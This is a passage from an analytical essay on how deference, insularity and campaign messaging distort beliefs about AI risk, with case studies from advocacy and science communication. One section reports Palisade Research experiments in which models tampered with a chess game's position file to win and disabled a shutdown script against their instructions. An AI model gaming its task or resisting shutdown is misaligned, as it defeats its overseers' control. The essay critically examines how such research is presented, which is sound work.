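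The forecaster remarked that MIRI paid people to make its case while no institute paid anyone to argue that MIRI was wrong. The balance of paid effort has since changed. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a spring 2026 article, describes Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by venture capitalists and AI executives. The network had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed to have raised $140 million. On the other side, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave more than $205 million between January 2024 and late 2025 to groups working on what it calls "navigating transformative AI".

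Coefficient Giving funds research and training as well as advocacy, while political committees spend their money to influence elections and legislation. An advertisement against AI regulation is no substitute for the patient work that the forecaster found missing. Academics such as Narayanan and Kapoor come closer to that work, with detailed arguments against relying on extinction estimates. Someone weighing the public debate in 2026 therefore has to allow for the filtering of arguments on both sides, and the amounts spent don't show which side's filtering is stronger.

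### Five colleagues, one forecast

Deference also creates false confidence, by making one opinion look like several. Suppose a respected forecaster says the risk is high, and this is strong enough evidence to double the odds. The new researcher should move from 10% to 18%. If five of her colleagues have adopted the forecaster's view and she counts each as a separate source, she doubles the odds five times and reaches 78%. She should have stayed at 18%, because her colleagues' agreement adds no evidence beyond the forecaster's opinion.

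Partial deference is harder to spot. Suppose the forecaster says 40%, and three colleagues would say 4%, 8% and 12% on their own. Each averages her own figure with the forecaster's, so they report 22%, 24% and 26%. They now seem to have reached nearly the same answer independently. The four stated estimates average 28%, but the four original opinions average 16%.

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, gave people a puzzle in which several messages drew on the same source. Four computers each made an equally reliable estimate of an unknown number, such as 12, 9, 10 and 0. Participants saw the first computer's estimate (12) and three messages that averaged it with each of the others (10.5, 11 and 6). They could recover the original estimates and average them to get the right answer, 7.75. Averaging the four numbers they saw gives 9.88 instead, because it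 puts 62.5% of the weight on the first computer rather than the correct 25%.

The participants knew how the computer had produced the messages, but most either corrected fully or barely corrected at all. On a scale from 0 (full correction) to 1 (none), Enke and Zimmermann found a median of 0.68, compared with 0.05 in a group that saw the original estimates. Each group had 47 people. Higher pay barely changed the median, which was 0.65. The error largely disappeared when there were only two messages, or when participants saw both versions of the puzzle and could notice how they differed. Most people can evidently do the arithmetic once they realize they need to. A manager could help by asking colleagues what they thought before they heard anyone else's number.

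Surveys of experts have the same problem. The Samotsvety forecaster wanted to know what people in industry conclude from working with advanced AI, but suspected that some of them had already absorbed the safety community's concerns. The 1,321 researchers in the 2023 survey gave fewer than 1,321 independent judgments, and nobody knows how many fewer.

In an information cascade, people adopt a view because others hold it, even against their own evidence. For example, suppose ten colleagues say in turn whether a new model is dangerous, starting from even odds. Each has private evidence that points the right way two times in three. If the first two say "dangerous", the third should agree even if her own evidence points the other way, because their combined evidence outweighs hers. Everyone after her should do the same. Ten answers of "dangerous" would support odds of 1,024 to 1 if each person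 had relied only on their own evidence, but only the first two did, so the answers support odds of just 4 to 1. If the model is safe, there is a one in nine chance that the first two both get it wrong and the rest follow them.

Pure cascades seem to be uncommon. In the experiments reviewed in *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013), they are rare and short-lived because people give their own evidence too much weight. Double counting is probably the more serious problem for an organization, since it can happen even if everyone gives their own evidence some weight.

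### When denial spreads and when it corrects itself

Colleagues can break a cascade by showing each other their private evidence. That wouldn't help in the situation Bénabou models, where everyone sees the same bad news and many decide not to believe it.

In the model, people working on a joint project learn that it may be failing. Each can accept the news and stop, or play it down and carry on. Playing it down lets them keep looking forward to success, but they may waste more effort. Their choice depends on how their colleagues' optimism affects them.

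One person's denial sometimes helps their colleagues. If a bank's staff stay optimistic and keep making safe loans through a mild recession, their work still benefits everyone at the bank. This makes the bad news less bad and easier for each colleague to accept, which limits further denial. But if the bank is buying risky mortgages, every colleague who ignores the warnings makes the eventual losses larger. The truth becomes more painful to face, which tempts the next person to ignore it too. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion".

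In this second case, the same organization can settle into either realism or denial if

probability of bad news × difference in value between the good and bad cases < share of each person's payoff that depends on colleagues × harm in the bad case.

Suppose that carrying on is worth 10 if the project is sound and −5 if it isn't, and that bad news has a 20% chance. Then 5 times the share that depends on colleagues must exceed 0.2 × 15, or 3, so the share must exceed 60%. People must also care about hope to an intermediate degree, since those who care very little will face the facts whatever their colleagues do, and those who care very strongly will not face them in either case.

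Closed groups whose members have few ways out are therefore the most vulnerable. Worse news may make them face reality, but it can also push a previously realistic group into denial if its members' fates are closely tied. Beliefs also spread mainly from the top down, because workers can lose their jobs over a manager's mistakes, while a worker's mistakes do the manager little harm. If a leader and fifty employees share a risk estimate, much of the agreement may come from the leader's influence.

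An AI company fits the harmful case fairly well. If its model is dangerous, every colleague who keeps building it increases the danger, and employees may have shares and reputations at stake. A campaign group is less straightforward. Bénabou gives political mobilization as an example of useful optimism, so exaggerated hopes of winning may do little harm and correct themselves. But learning that AI is much safer than the group thought would be good news for the members' lives and bad news for their careers and reputations, and Bénabou's model doesn't establish which would matter more to them. If career worries mattered more, each colleague who kept repeating the old estimate would increase the eventual embarrassment, and denial could spread.

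In the model, denial can spread this way, but the evidence that it does in practice comes mainly from case studies. In one comparison from the US housing bubble, mid-level managers who packaged mortgages for sale were more likely to buy a house at the peak than lawyers in real estate or analysts who covered other industries, and they were slower to sell as prices fell. They had apparently come to believe what their business depended on. Bénabou also relies on experiments in which people discounted bad news about their own intelligence, though such experiments have had mixed results.

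The model also explains why an organization should protect dissent before bad news arrives. Once it has arrived, members who depend on hope may all prefer not to hear it. If they know in advance that someone will be free to raise it again, they gain less by ignoring it.

### A field that trains, funds and publishes itself

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, published in December 2025, describes how AI safety researchers built their own institutions outside universities. Newcomers learn the field in programmes such as MATS, which pairs them with mentors and has become nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. A small circle of donors connected to effective altruism pays for much of the training and for the nonprofits that hire the graduates. Many researchers publish first on LessWrong, a community forum, or on the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot that newcomers can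 join only if existing members trust them. In London and the San Francisco Bay Area, colleagues often live and socialise together.

Each of these arrangements can filter evidence or make one opinion look like several. A 2025 paper quoted by the publication Transformer warned that a small, overlapping group of researchers had written most of the studies reporting that AI systems scheme against their users. Those researchers already expected very powerful AI soon, and the paper compared their studies to research in which scientists had overestimated the language abilities of apes. Even if the experiments are all sound, ten such studies provide less independent evidence than ten by unconnected teams. A small group can also make a research topic fashionable. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributed the popularity of one approach to understanding the inner workings of AI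 models to the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and allied grantmakers.

Filtering at AI companies can favour the opposite conclusion. A former OpenAI employee said that many policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications, and that this discouraged people from starting projects they might not be allowed to publish. Another former researcher there reported "a much, much lower bar" for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides. An outsider who reads both literatures therefore sees alarming results from people who expected to be alarmed, along with reassuring results that a company approved for publication.

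Researchers defend these habits mainly because they save time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Alex Altair, who was recruiting for a small research team, found it much easier to hire people he already knew than to vet strangers. Peer review in computer science has also become unreliable, and some overworked reviewers have ChatGPT do their reviews. The field also had few outsiders to consult for most of its history, because most academics dismissed its concerns.

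Speed is a good reason to publish before a journal has approved a paper, but a weaker reason to seek comments only from friends, since a stranger can read a draft in the same week. The argument for speed also depends partly on the belief that AI will advance very soon, which is the belief that most needs checking. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center observed that people who expect human-level AI to take off within two years may feel that they can't stand around writing papers. If their forecast is wrong, they have skipped some of the criticism that might have helped them correct it.

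Transformer's account consists mostly of interviews and examples, so it shows that the field is closely connected but not how much those connections have distorted its conclusions. The criticism is somewhat more credible because it targets the circle of Coefficient Giving, which provides most of Transformer's funding. There is also evidence that the field is less uniform than its social ties suggest. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts about how they expected advanced AI to develop and what could go wrong. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is AI taking control from people, but more of them opposed standard views than the interviewer had expected. When asked about the community's mistakes, the experts named its insularity among their biggest complaints, as Transformer later reported.

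Those disagreements make it unlikely that everyone is repeating a single forecaster. But the interviewer spoke only to people who had chosen to work on AI safety, so their disagreements about how a catastrophe might happen are weak evidence about whether they have fairly considered the case against expecting one.

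## What simplified public messages do to beliefs inside

A campaign's own staff hear its public messages more often than anyone else. They write the leaflets, repeat the slogans to journalists and listen to colleagues doing the same. These messages have to be short, sometimes only a few words on a protest sign, so they leave out much of what the staff believe. The staff can keep their own beliefs accurate only if they remember what they left out.

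### Ways to say more or less than one believes

The mildest simplification is to leave out qualifications. "Pause AI" doesn't specify which systems, for how long or on whose authority. But readers expect a slogan to be incomplete, and staff who forget the details can look them up in the full proposal.

A campaign can also choose favourable examples. A safety group might publicize the models that resisted being shut down and leave out those that complied, while an AI company might advertise the diagnoses its model got right and not the ones it got wrong. The examples may all be true, but staff who hear only these may come to think they are typical.

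Overstating one's certainty is a more serious fault. In the 2023 *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, said it would feel almost dishonest to yell for a policy that he thought had at least a 20% chance of making things worse. An executive who has similar doubts about a new model's safeguards but tells legislators that they work commits the same fault in the other direction.

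A campaign may also make a false claim, knowingly or not. In early 2024 the campaign group PauseAI US announced a protest against OpenAI for changing its charter, the document that sets out the company's mission. OpenAI had changed only its usage policy, which governs what customers may do with its products.

People who want to seem respectable sometimes understate their worry. One safety researcher complained that the policy professionals they met were afraid to mention extinction or a pause. A former OpenAI employee wrote that AI companies had made it uncool to say that racing ahead might well kill everyone, and that peer pressure affects even people who think they are immune. Suppose five analysts each privately put the risk at 20% but say 5% in meetings. To a newcomer, 5% will look like the consensus, even though nobody has argued for it. She will think her own 20% is alarmist and may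 start saying 5% too.

### Switching between advocacy and analysis

Miles asked Holly Elmore, who organizes protests for a pause and later became director of PauseAI US, how anyone becomes confident enough for activism. His own sign at a recent protest had read "Careful Now", partly because he couldn't think of much else that he fully endorsed and that would fit on a sign. Elmore replied that a campaign message can lose specificity and still be true. In her view, people who see "Pause AI" learn that AI is dangerous and that there is a feasible solution, so a campaigner who is sure of that much can use the slogan while unsure about the details. She also wasn't very concerned if people came away with a picture of AI that leaned toward danger, because she had little room and put the most serious issue first. This concedes more than a loss of specificity, because it accepts that the audience's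 picture will be biased as well as imprecise.

A vague slogan can also hide disagreement inside a campaign. Miles worried that people would take "Pause AI" to include narrow, useful systems, while Elmore thought she meant to pause deployment as well as development. One of her co-organizers wasn't sure a pause would be good, but was more confident that advocating one was. All three could use the same slogan, so an organization can't tell from the slogan what its members believe.

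Miles worried mainly that trying to persuade others could distort a person's own beliefs. He compared careful thinking to making computer chips in a clean room, and political argument to mud wrestling. Someone might choose a phrase because it persuades, forget why they chose it and come to believe it. They would also have a motive to feel as confident as they had sounded. Miles doubted that people could avoid this by switching between honest inquiry and political pragmatism, because he thought keeping separate rules for each already compromises the honesty. Elmore thought people could switch, and said the fear of contamination reminded her of scrupulosity, an obsessive fear of doing wrong.

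Elmore later defended this view with a metaphor from the writer Julia Galef, in which scouts try to draw an accurate map and soldiers defend a position. She argued that a map is useless unless someone acts on it. She planned her campaigns as a scout and behaved as a soldier at protests, and she thought that doing both had improved her map. She also compared campaigners to the bed nets that charities hand out against malaria, which would help nobody if they hesitated over their possible harms. She therefore thought campaigners should work through their doubts before a campaign begins.

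One reader answered that many of PauseAI's opponents had done their own scouting and reached a different conclusion. These opponents feared that a pause would let China get ahead, drive AI companies to countries with weaker rules, or polarize the issue before the risks were clear. Another reader objected that people can act on information without tailoring what they say to persuade others. But an animal-welfare campaigner agreed with Elmore and said that some of the most resolute soldiers they knew were also the scouts they most admired.

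Elmore's impression that advocacy hasn't harmed her judgment is weak evidence, because the advisers in Moore and colleagues' experiment barely noticed a large bias in their own estimates. The experiments with debaters don't support the most anxious critics either, since preparing a case moved the two sides only 7 percentage points apart. The comparison with bed nets is weak because campaigners can learn from their work, and those who talk to opponents every week keep hearing things that might change the plan. Campaigners who settle their doubts beforehand therefore need set times to reopen them.

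### Methods that favour the truth

A critic of AI protests argued that a movement should rely on methods that work better for people who are right, such as detailed argument. Slogans and emotional appeals help whichever side is better at them. A movement's methods also affect who joins, and new members influence which methods it uses next. The critic cited environmentalism as a warning. It won over the public but also opposed nuclear power and genetically modified crops, which the critic thought damaged its own cause.

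A PauseAI supporter replied by citing the abolitionists, the suffragettes and the civil rights movement. The supporter also thought AI was a simpler issue than climate change, because people need only grasp that creating something smarter than oneself is dangerous. In the supporter's view, a movement could have broad appeal and stay honest, since a leader could tell artists who had lost work to AI that her own main concern was extinction and still campaign alongside them. This is a good model for a coalition, because nobody has to pretend to share anyone else's reasons. But the supporter also argued that only emotional appeals persuade large numbers of people, and that even a mass movement with questionable reasoning would probably have helped the world prepare for pandemics. That is an argument for accepting some inaccuracy, and it weakens the claim that a movement can stay accurate. Both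 sides also picked the movements that suited them, so their historical examples are weak evidence.

### Vegan advocacy within effective altruism

A campaign can also stifle discussion among its own allies. Elizabeth van Nostrand (2023), in *EA Vegan Advocacy is not truthseeking, and it's everyone's problem*, argued that advocates of veganism within effective altruism had made it difficult to ask questions about nutrition. A few said openly that people shouldn't share true information if it led to outcomes the advocates disliked. Others attacked claims she had explicitly disowned, or implied things they wouldn't defend when she asked. After more than a dozen comments, one fierce disagreement turned out to be almost entirely about how important the facts were.

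Van Nostrand also found that advocates cited weak studies and moved on to others when she pointed out the flaws. She checked what looked like the strongest source for a post claiming that cats can live on vegan food. Only four of the studies it reviewed used blood tests. Those four covered 39 animals in total, and more than half of the animals had eaten vegetarian food, not vegan. After further exchanges the post's author fell back on a theoretical argument that he could have given at the start.

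By her account, people eventually stopped discussing the drawbacks of veganism in the movement's public Facebook groups and complained to each other in private. New members heard the moral case for veganism but not the practical difficulties, and some suffered as a result. The public message had displaced the discussion that might have corrected it. Advocates who thought the health risks were small could no longer check, because the people who knew otherwise no longer spoke up in public.

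Van Nostrand's evidence has serious limits. Most of her examples were comments on her own posts, and she didn't try to collect a representative sample, although she included counterexamples. Some of the people she criticized said she had misdescribed them. Mendonca replied that a comment van Nostrand had cited never compared a study of Seventh-day Adventists to a randomized trial, and had noted that the study's findings were weak. Another reader checked her first case and found that she had misstated the commenter's view of badly planned vegan diets.

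Van Nostrand also estimated that 20% of vegans and vegetarians develop health problems, a figure she considered conservative but possibly too high. A critic objected that it relied on self-reports. She answered that the data came from Faunalytics, a research group that wants to reduce animal suffering and so had little reason to inflate the figure. That makes deliberate exaggeration unlikely, but people who gave up the diet may still have blamed their health when they quit for other reasons.

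Van Nostrand accepted that advocates would use short messages. She was willing to treat "all diet switches have transition costs" as a fair simplification of a more complicated truth. In return, she wanted advocates to teach new vegans about nutrition and to correct allies who made false claims.

### Greenpeace's 5,500 tons of oil

In the spring of 1995 Greenpeace activists occupied the Brent Spar, an oil storage platform that Shell planned to sink at sea. On 16 June the group claimed that more than 5,500 tons of oil remained on board (Hacke, 2023). Shell gave up its plan amid consumer boycotts. *Greenpeace Admits Error Against Shell* (Los Angeles Times, 1995) reported that Greenpeace apologized for the figure in September. The group's sampling equipment had stuck in a pipe and never reached the storage tank.

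Surveyors hired by Shell later found up to 100 tons, according to the same newspaper's *Study Finds Shell Underestimated Oil Threat* (1995). Each side's error had favoured its own position, since Greenpeace's figure was at least 55 times too high and Shell's estimate of 53 tons was about half the surveyors' maximum.

Greenpeace still maintained that it had been right to stop the dumping. In The Independent's *Brent Spar hangover*, it argued that the affair had aroused strong feelings because Shell and the British government had used science as a false justification for their own interests. If the objection was one of principle, the campaign didn't need the tonnage figure, which activists published only after they had boarded the platform. Greenpeace could therefore admit the error without abandoning its demand. The Independent's *Better to blunder than to lie* called the error a stupid mistake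 but said the open apology set Greenpeace apart from governments.

### Thirty minutes of smoke

The campaigners criticized in *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects* (Siegel, 2007) were slower to correct themselves. Michael Siegel, a public health researcher, had testified for smoking bans in more than 50 cities. The case for bans was already strong, since long-term exposure to secondhand smoke raises the risk of cardiovascular disease by 20 to 50%, according to an official estimate he cites. Yet the group Action on Smoking and Health claimed that as little as 30 minutes of exposure could raise a nonsmoker's risk of a fatal heart attack to that of a smoker.

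The experiment behind this claim found that half an hour of smoke made the lining of nonsmokers' heart arteries work about as poorly as smokers' do, but it found no change in the nonsmokers' resting blood flow. Siegel pointed out that a single fatty meal can also impair artery linings, and nobody concludes that one meal causes heart attacks in healthy people. He accepted that a brief exposure might trigger an attack in someone with severe heart disease. The campaigners made this defensible warning false by leaving out the qualification about severe heart disease.

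Siegel collected similar claims from 28 organizations. Many relied on the same experiment, and three warned of "stiffened, clogged arteries" in nearly identical words. A campaigner who saw the claim on a dozen respectable websites could easily have stopped doubting it, even though the websites added almost no independent evidence.

Siegel says that when he objected, colleagues called him a traitor, accused him of taking tobacco money and expelled him from an email list, but nobody offered a scientific rebuttal. The person who removed him said his messages had lowered the quality of the discussion. Siegel's account is only one side of the dispute, but if it is accurate, the list's members lost a critic who shared their goal and had read the studies.

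### Palisade Research: demonstration or persuasion?

Palisade Research is a nonprofit that tests AI models and briefs policymakers. *High Integrity Research Practices at Palisade*, by its research lead (Volkov, 2025), says that Palisade builds demonstrations of AI risks for policymakers and describes how it records every interaction with a model so that its results can withstand scrutiny. People in the AI safety community have argued about whether work meant to demonstrate risks to policymakers counts as research.

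In one experiment, Palisade told models to win against a powerful chess program. Some of them altered the file that stored the position instead of just playing. Palisade called this "hacking". A critic thought the word suggested breaking into a forbidden system. The researchers had given the models access to the files, invited them to look around and told them to win. Defenders replied that the paper stated these instructions openly and that several other models given the same instructions never tampered with the game.

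In another experiment, run by Palisade, some models disabled a script that was about to shut them down, even when their instructions told them to allow it. Two outside researchers, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, found that this stopped when the prompt said the shutdown instruction took precedence over all others. Palisade's staff replied that the same wording hadn't stopped it in every model they tried. Both groups agreed that the models seemed to be resisting shutdown to finish their task, rather than from a general drive to survive.

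Some of these details disappeared when Palisade Research addressed donors. Its December 2025 appeal, *Help keep AI under human control*, repeated the shutdown result without the outside finding. It attributed the chess result to OpenAI's o1, but in the online discussion that followed, a Palisade employee said o1 never tampered with the game and o1-preview, an earlier version, did. The appeal also quoted a congressman who had cited Palisade's work and said that AI had "chosen on occasion to further its goals". It did concede that such experiments mostly show what a model can do, and show less about when and why it does it. Palisade's staff were more cautious in discussion with other researchers. They didn't consider current models dangerous in the way that worried them most, and thought people too readily credited AI with long-term intentions.

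The broader objection was that Palisade looks for alarming results. An employee explained that staff identify steps in the argument for AI risk that listeners doubt, then search for experiments that demonstrate them. The employee said Palisade would publish inconvenient findings too. That helps, but the results will still be skewed if staff mostly search where they expect to find something alarming.

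How hard a team searches for alarming results also matters. Suppose a harmless model would look alarming in 5% of tests by chance. A team that runs 20 tests has a 64% chance of finding at least one alarming result, compared with 10% for a team that runs two. Palisade's staff said they found shutdown resistance in roughly the second thing they tried. They have since released nearly all their exploratory runs and drafted an account of how they chose the experiment. A reader who knows how hard the team searched can discount the evidence by about the right amount, so the experiments can be useful research even though Palisade also uses them to persuade.

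### PauseAI US and the Pentagon

PauseAI US planned a general protest for February 2024, then added a specific demand after OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy and news broke that it would work with the Pentagon. While drafting the press release, Elmore began writing "charter" for both OpenAI's charter and its usage policy, and her proofreaders missed it. She said afterwards that hearing herself repeat the mistake had half convinced her that OpenAI had broken a much more serious commitment. This is one person's recollection, but it closely resembles what Miles had feared, and it happened even though Elmore used the wrong word by accident. When she noticed the error, she spent hours correcting it, added a note to the announcement and told the protesters in a group chat that the real change was a lot less bad.

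Mikhail Samin (2024), in *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project*, argued that the corrected announcement was still misleading. It didn't mention that OpenAI was working with the Pentagon on open-source cybersecurity tools and discussing how to prevent suicide among veterans, or that its policy still banned weapons development. Samin's housemate no longer wanted to attend the protest after learning this, and three or four pro-Palestinian activists came to the protest to oppose military uses of AI. Samin proposed a useful test of such messaging, which is whether people become more willing to support a protest as they learn more of the details.

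Elmore replied that she hadn't expected readers to assume the work involved weapons. She said she and her proofreaders had thought about the issue for so long that they no longer saw how a newcomer would read the text. Samin had warned her in January that people without the context might misunderstand, but Elmore said she had taken this as a request for more detail than an announcement had room for. Samin came to suspect that the organizers knew the message was misleading. Elmore called it an honest mistake and objected to the word "deceptive" because it implies intent. A third reader found the text significantly misleading but declined to judge anyone's motives, which can't be determined from the published messages.

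Elmore decided that her first employee would check all future communications. Someone who knows the campaign well may catch a wrong word, but is likely to share its blind spots. Asking a stranger to read the announcement for a minute and then explain what OpenAI was doing for the Pentagon would probably have revealed the problem. Palisade already runs sessions a little like this. In 2025 it explained AI to small groups about 65 times to learn what they misunderstood, mainly so it could explain its case better. A campaign could use such sessions to find out whether people leave believing something false.

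## How audiences judge experts who take a side

An AI organization that campaigns openly may lose the trust of the people it wants to inform. Researchers who fear this may avoid advocacy or soften what they say about the evidence. Audiences judge an expert's competence, honesty and independence (whether she could have reached a different conclusion). Taking a side can affect one of these but not the others. For example, a listener may think someone who campaigns for a pause in AI development is competent and honest, but doubt that she would ever report that AI was safe.

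### Scientists who recommend a policy

In 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues showed American adults a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of six versions of a Facebook post by him. The versions ranged from plain information to support for a specific policy, as one of the team explains in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. Most of the 1,235 respondents found Wilson no less credible when he advocated policies, according to The Scientist's *The Science of Science Advocacy*. His credibility fell only when he recommended building more nuclear power plants, not when he supported limits on carbon dioxide.

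*The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch experiment in which 996 people were given a professor's article about replacing garden tiles with plants. For about half of them, the researchers had added personal remarks and recommendations, such as a plea to get rid of the tiles. Readers rated the advocating professor slightly more credible overall, with every group's average between 5.1 and 5.3 on a seven-point scale. His rating for sensitivity rose most, while his ratings for expertise and trustworthiness didn't clearly change. Advocacy divided readers a little, because those who worried less about climate change tended to trust the advocate less than the neutral author. Reading the advocacy version didn't make people noticeably keener to change their own gardens.

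Garden tiles are far less controversial than a halt to AI development. Both experiments also measured credibility by averaging nine ratings of competence, integrity and goodwill, none of which covered impartiality. A scientist who seemed less independent but more caring could therefore get the same average. An earlier study that van Sebille and colleagues describe found roughly this pattern. Advocacy made a hypothetical climate scientist seem less objective but no less honest, and people thought the scientist was acting more in society's interest. In the same study, 74% of Americans and 70% of Germans said climate scientists should advocate specific policies. People can evidently want experts to take a side and still discount what those experts say afterwards.

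### Journals that endorse a candidate

Experts lose much more trust when they support a politician. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, surveyed 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021. Half read about the scientific journal *Nature*'s 2020 endorsement of Joe Biden for president, and the others read about its new visual design. Among Trump supporters, the endorsement lowered trust in the journal's impartiality by 0.63 standard deviations. Audiences also don't fully separate competence from independence. An endorsement reveals little about how much a journal knows, but Trump supporters' trust that *Nature* was well informed fell even further, by 0.85.

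Zhang then offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new COVID variants. Among Trump supporters, 37% of those who had read about the design asked for the article from *Nature*, compared with 23% of those who had read about the endorsement. The endorsement also lowered Trump supporters' trust in American scientists generally, by about 0.15 standard deviations. Biden supporters who read about it considered the journal slightly more knowledgeable, and hardly anyone changed their opinion of the candidates.

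Syropoulos and colleagues found a similar effect in three experiments with 6,281 people, published as *Presidential candidate endorsements by scientific journals decrease trust in science* (2026). According to Pielke's *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions*, everyone read a neutral description of a journal, and some also read excerpts from its actual endorsement. Those who read the excerpts trusted science less. Trust fell among both moderates and conservatives but didn't clearly change among liberals.

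Individual scientists also lose credibility when they show partisanship. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, asked 1,700 Americans to rate invented academics whose profiles included political posts modelled on real tweets. Respondents rated a strong Republican 39% less credible than a neutral academic, and a strong Democrat 11% less credible. The drop was 9% for a moderate Republican and 7% for a moderate Democrat. A second sample of 2,000 people produced the same main findings.

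### Why some stands cost more than others

The simplest explanation for the different results is that half the country learns from a party endorsement that the expert is on the other side, but usually can't tell this from a policy recommendation. Still, in a further experiment by Alabrese and colleagues, Republicans gave less credit to economists who shared politically charged research that conflicted with their views, even when the economists signalled no party. In *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* (2018), Vraga, Myers and colleagues had 808 Americans read an article by the same fictional Dr Wilson about the dangers of marijuana, climate change, flu or severe weather. He proposed no solutions, yet readers sometimes inferred his politics from the topic, especially liberals who read about marijuana. If AI risk became a partisan issue,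 researchers could look partisan just for reporting a dangerous test result.

Some loss of trust is also rational, just as it can be rational to doubt a study with a surprising result, but a good reputation limits the loss. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is dangerous, and a research group announces that it is. The group is either reliable (right nine times in ten) or useless (right half the time). If the reader initially thought these equally likely, his trust in the group should fall from 50% to 34%, and his estimate of the danger should rise to 37%. If he was initially 95% sure that the group was reliable, his trust should fall only to 91%, and his estimate should rise to 65%.

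Expectations also matter. Trump supporters who had thought *Nature* would not endorse anyone lost two to three times as much trust as those who were certain it had endorsed someone. PauseAI announces its position in its name, so another statement in favour of a pause is unlikely to surprise anyone. A forecasting institute that people had thought neutral would risk losing more trust by making the same statement.

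Pielke also argues that taking a side does more harm to institutions than to individuals, and recalls an interview with Frank Press, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. In the 1980s, roughly 60% of the Academy's members signed a petition against Ronald Reagan's planned missile defence system. Press believed that politicians would then have dismissed any Academy report on the system, however balanced its authors, and the Academy never studied it. A body that tests AI models could lose its audience in the same way if most of its staff signed a petition for or against a pause, even if its tests were as sound as before. In *Science Shouldn't Be Political*, Hyde similarly accepts that politicized science can be objective but argues that it loses a great deal of trust.

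### How advocacy groups earn belief

Campaign groups can't avoid taking a side, so they need other ways to show that they are reliable. Gourevitch, Lake and Stein's book *The Credibility of Transnational NGOs* examines how charities and monitoring groups do this. Its opening chapter, *Beyond virtue* (2012), observes that people usually trust such groups because they seem virtuous, but that outsiders can rarely check their work. For example, friendly critics of the microlender Kiva said its website oversimplified its lending procedures, and they feared that the misrepresentation would damage microfinance as a whole.

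The closing chapter, *Credibility and compromises* (2012), describes several remedies. Groups publish their finances and set up governing bodies that limit conflicts of interest. Some also send costly signals, meaning actions that an insincere group would be unlikely to pay for. Rugmark, which certifies hand-woven rugs, built schools to show its commitment, because buyers couldn't see its effect on how the rugs were made. Kaleen, a rival label that manufacturers sponsored or controlled, had trouble winning consumers' support. Nonprofits that check AI companies face the same difficulty when those companies help fund them.

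The chapter also mentions that supporters of democracy ignore election monitors from authoritarian countries who certify every election, however corrupt. A verdict is informative only if it could have gone the other way. An AI company that approves every release in its safety reports has this problem, and so does a nonprofit that finds every new model alarming. Either would gain credibility by occasionally reporting a finding that hurt its own case, as Greenpeace did when it apologized for its figure on the Brent Spar.

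For a similar reason, a warning deserves extra weight when the person giving it stands to lose by it. Suppose a researcher at an AI company would resign and speak out with probability 10% if AI were very dangerous and 2% if it weren't. Her resignation multiplies the odds of danger by five, which raises a 10% estimate to 36%. An executive who gains attention and investors by calling the technology powerful might issue a warning with probability 50% if AI were very dangerous and 40% if it weren't. His warning raises the same 10% estimate only to 12%.

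The calculation applies to a researcher the listener picked in advance. A company with 1,000 such researchers would lose about 20 even if AI were safe, so a few resignations in the news are much weaker evidence than they seem. A departing researcher may also gain a book contract or a job at a campaign group. By the same reasoning, a campaigner who publicly lowers her risk estimate and loses donors deserves more attention than an executive who calls the company's product safe.

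Experts' actions can also undermine their message. In research that van Sebille and colleagues cite, people found climate scientists with large carbon footprints much less credible. People who warn about AI while building it may face a similar reaction, although their argument that someone more careless would otherwise take their place deserves to be judged on its merits.

### Understating a danger to stay credible

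Experts can also protect their credibility by softening their conclusions. In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argue that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They compared past projections by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, with later measurements. In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006.

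The IPCC's 2007 report projected that sea levels would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. IPCC scientists had assumed that polar ice would flow into the sea at a roughly constant rate, because their models couldn't predict how the flow would change. Some scientists soon published estimates as high as two metres. Leaving out changes in ice flow was defensible, but it also produced the less alarming number. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told researchers that many of the IPCC scientists' best guesses were worse than the figures in their report.

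Brysse and colleagues trace part of this caution to events like one in February 1992, when NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole formed. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf for ideological reasons, and a NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". The chemistry behind the warning was sound, and a severe Arctic ozone hole did appear in 2011.

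A penalty for one kind of error can bias even an expert who understands the evidence well. Suppose a scientist's uncertainty about sea level is a bell curve centred on 60 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 20. If critics punish each centimetre of overestimation twice as harshly as each centimetre of underestimation, the scientist would minimize the expected criticism by publishing a figure of 51. If the scientist worked for a group whose supporters punished underestimation twice as harshly as overestimation, that figure would be 69.

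Brysse and colleagues think this bias can affect what scientists believe as well as what they publish, because scientists value restraint and so demand more evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for a dull one. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, since the comparisons cover few projections, several use overlapping data, and the IPCC's first report overestimated warming. In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, Harvard climate researcher Alexis Berg reviewed an op-ed that made a stronger version of the claim. Berg replied that climate scientists' projections had been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s.

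Scientists may also fear losing more credibility than they actually would. Alabrese and colleagues surveyed 128 scientists, who expected a larger penalty for political posts than the experiments had found. Many hesitated to share political views at all. They face pressure from colleagues too. Kotcher told Eos in *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* that scientific institutions have a culture that discourages anything resembling advocacy.

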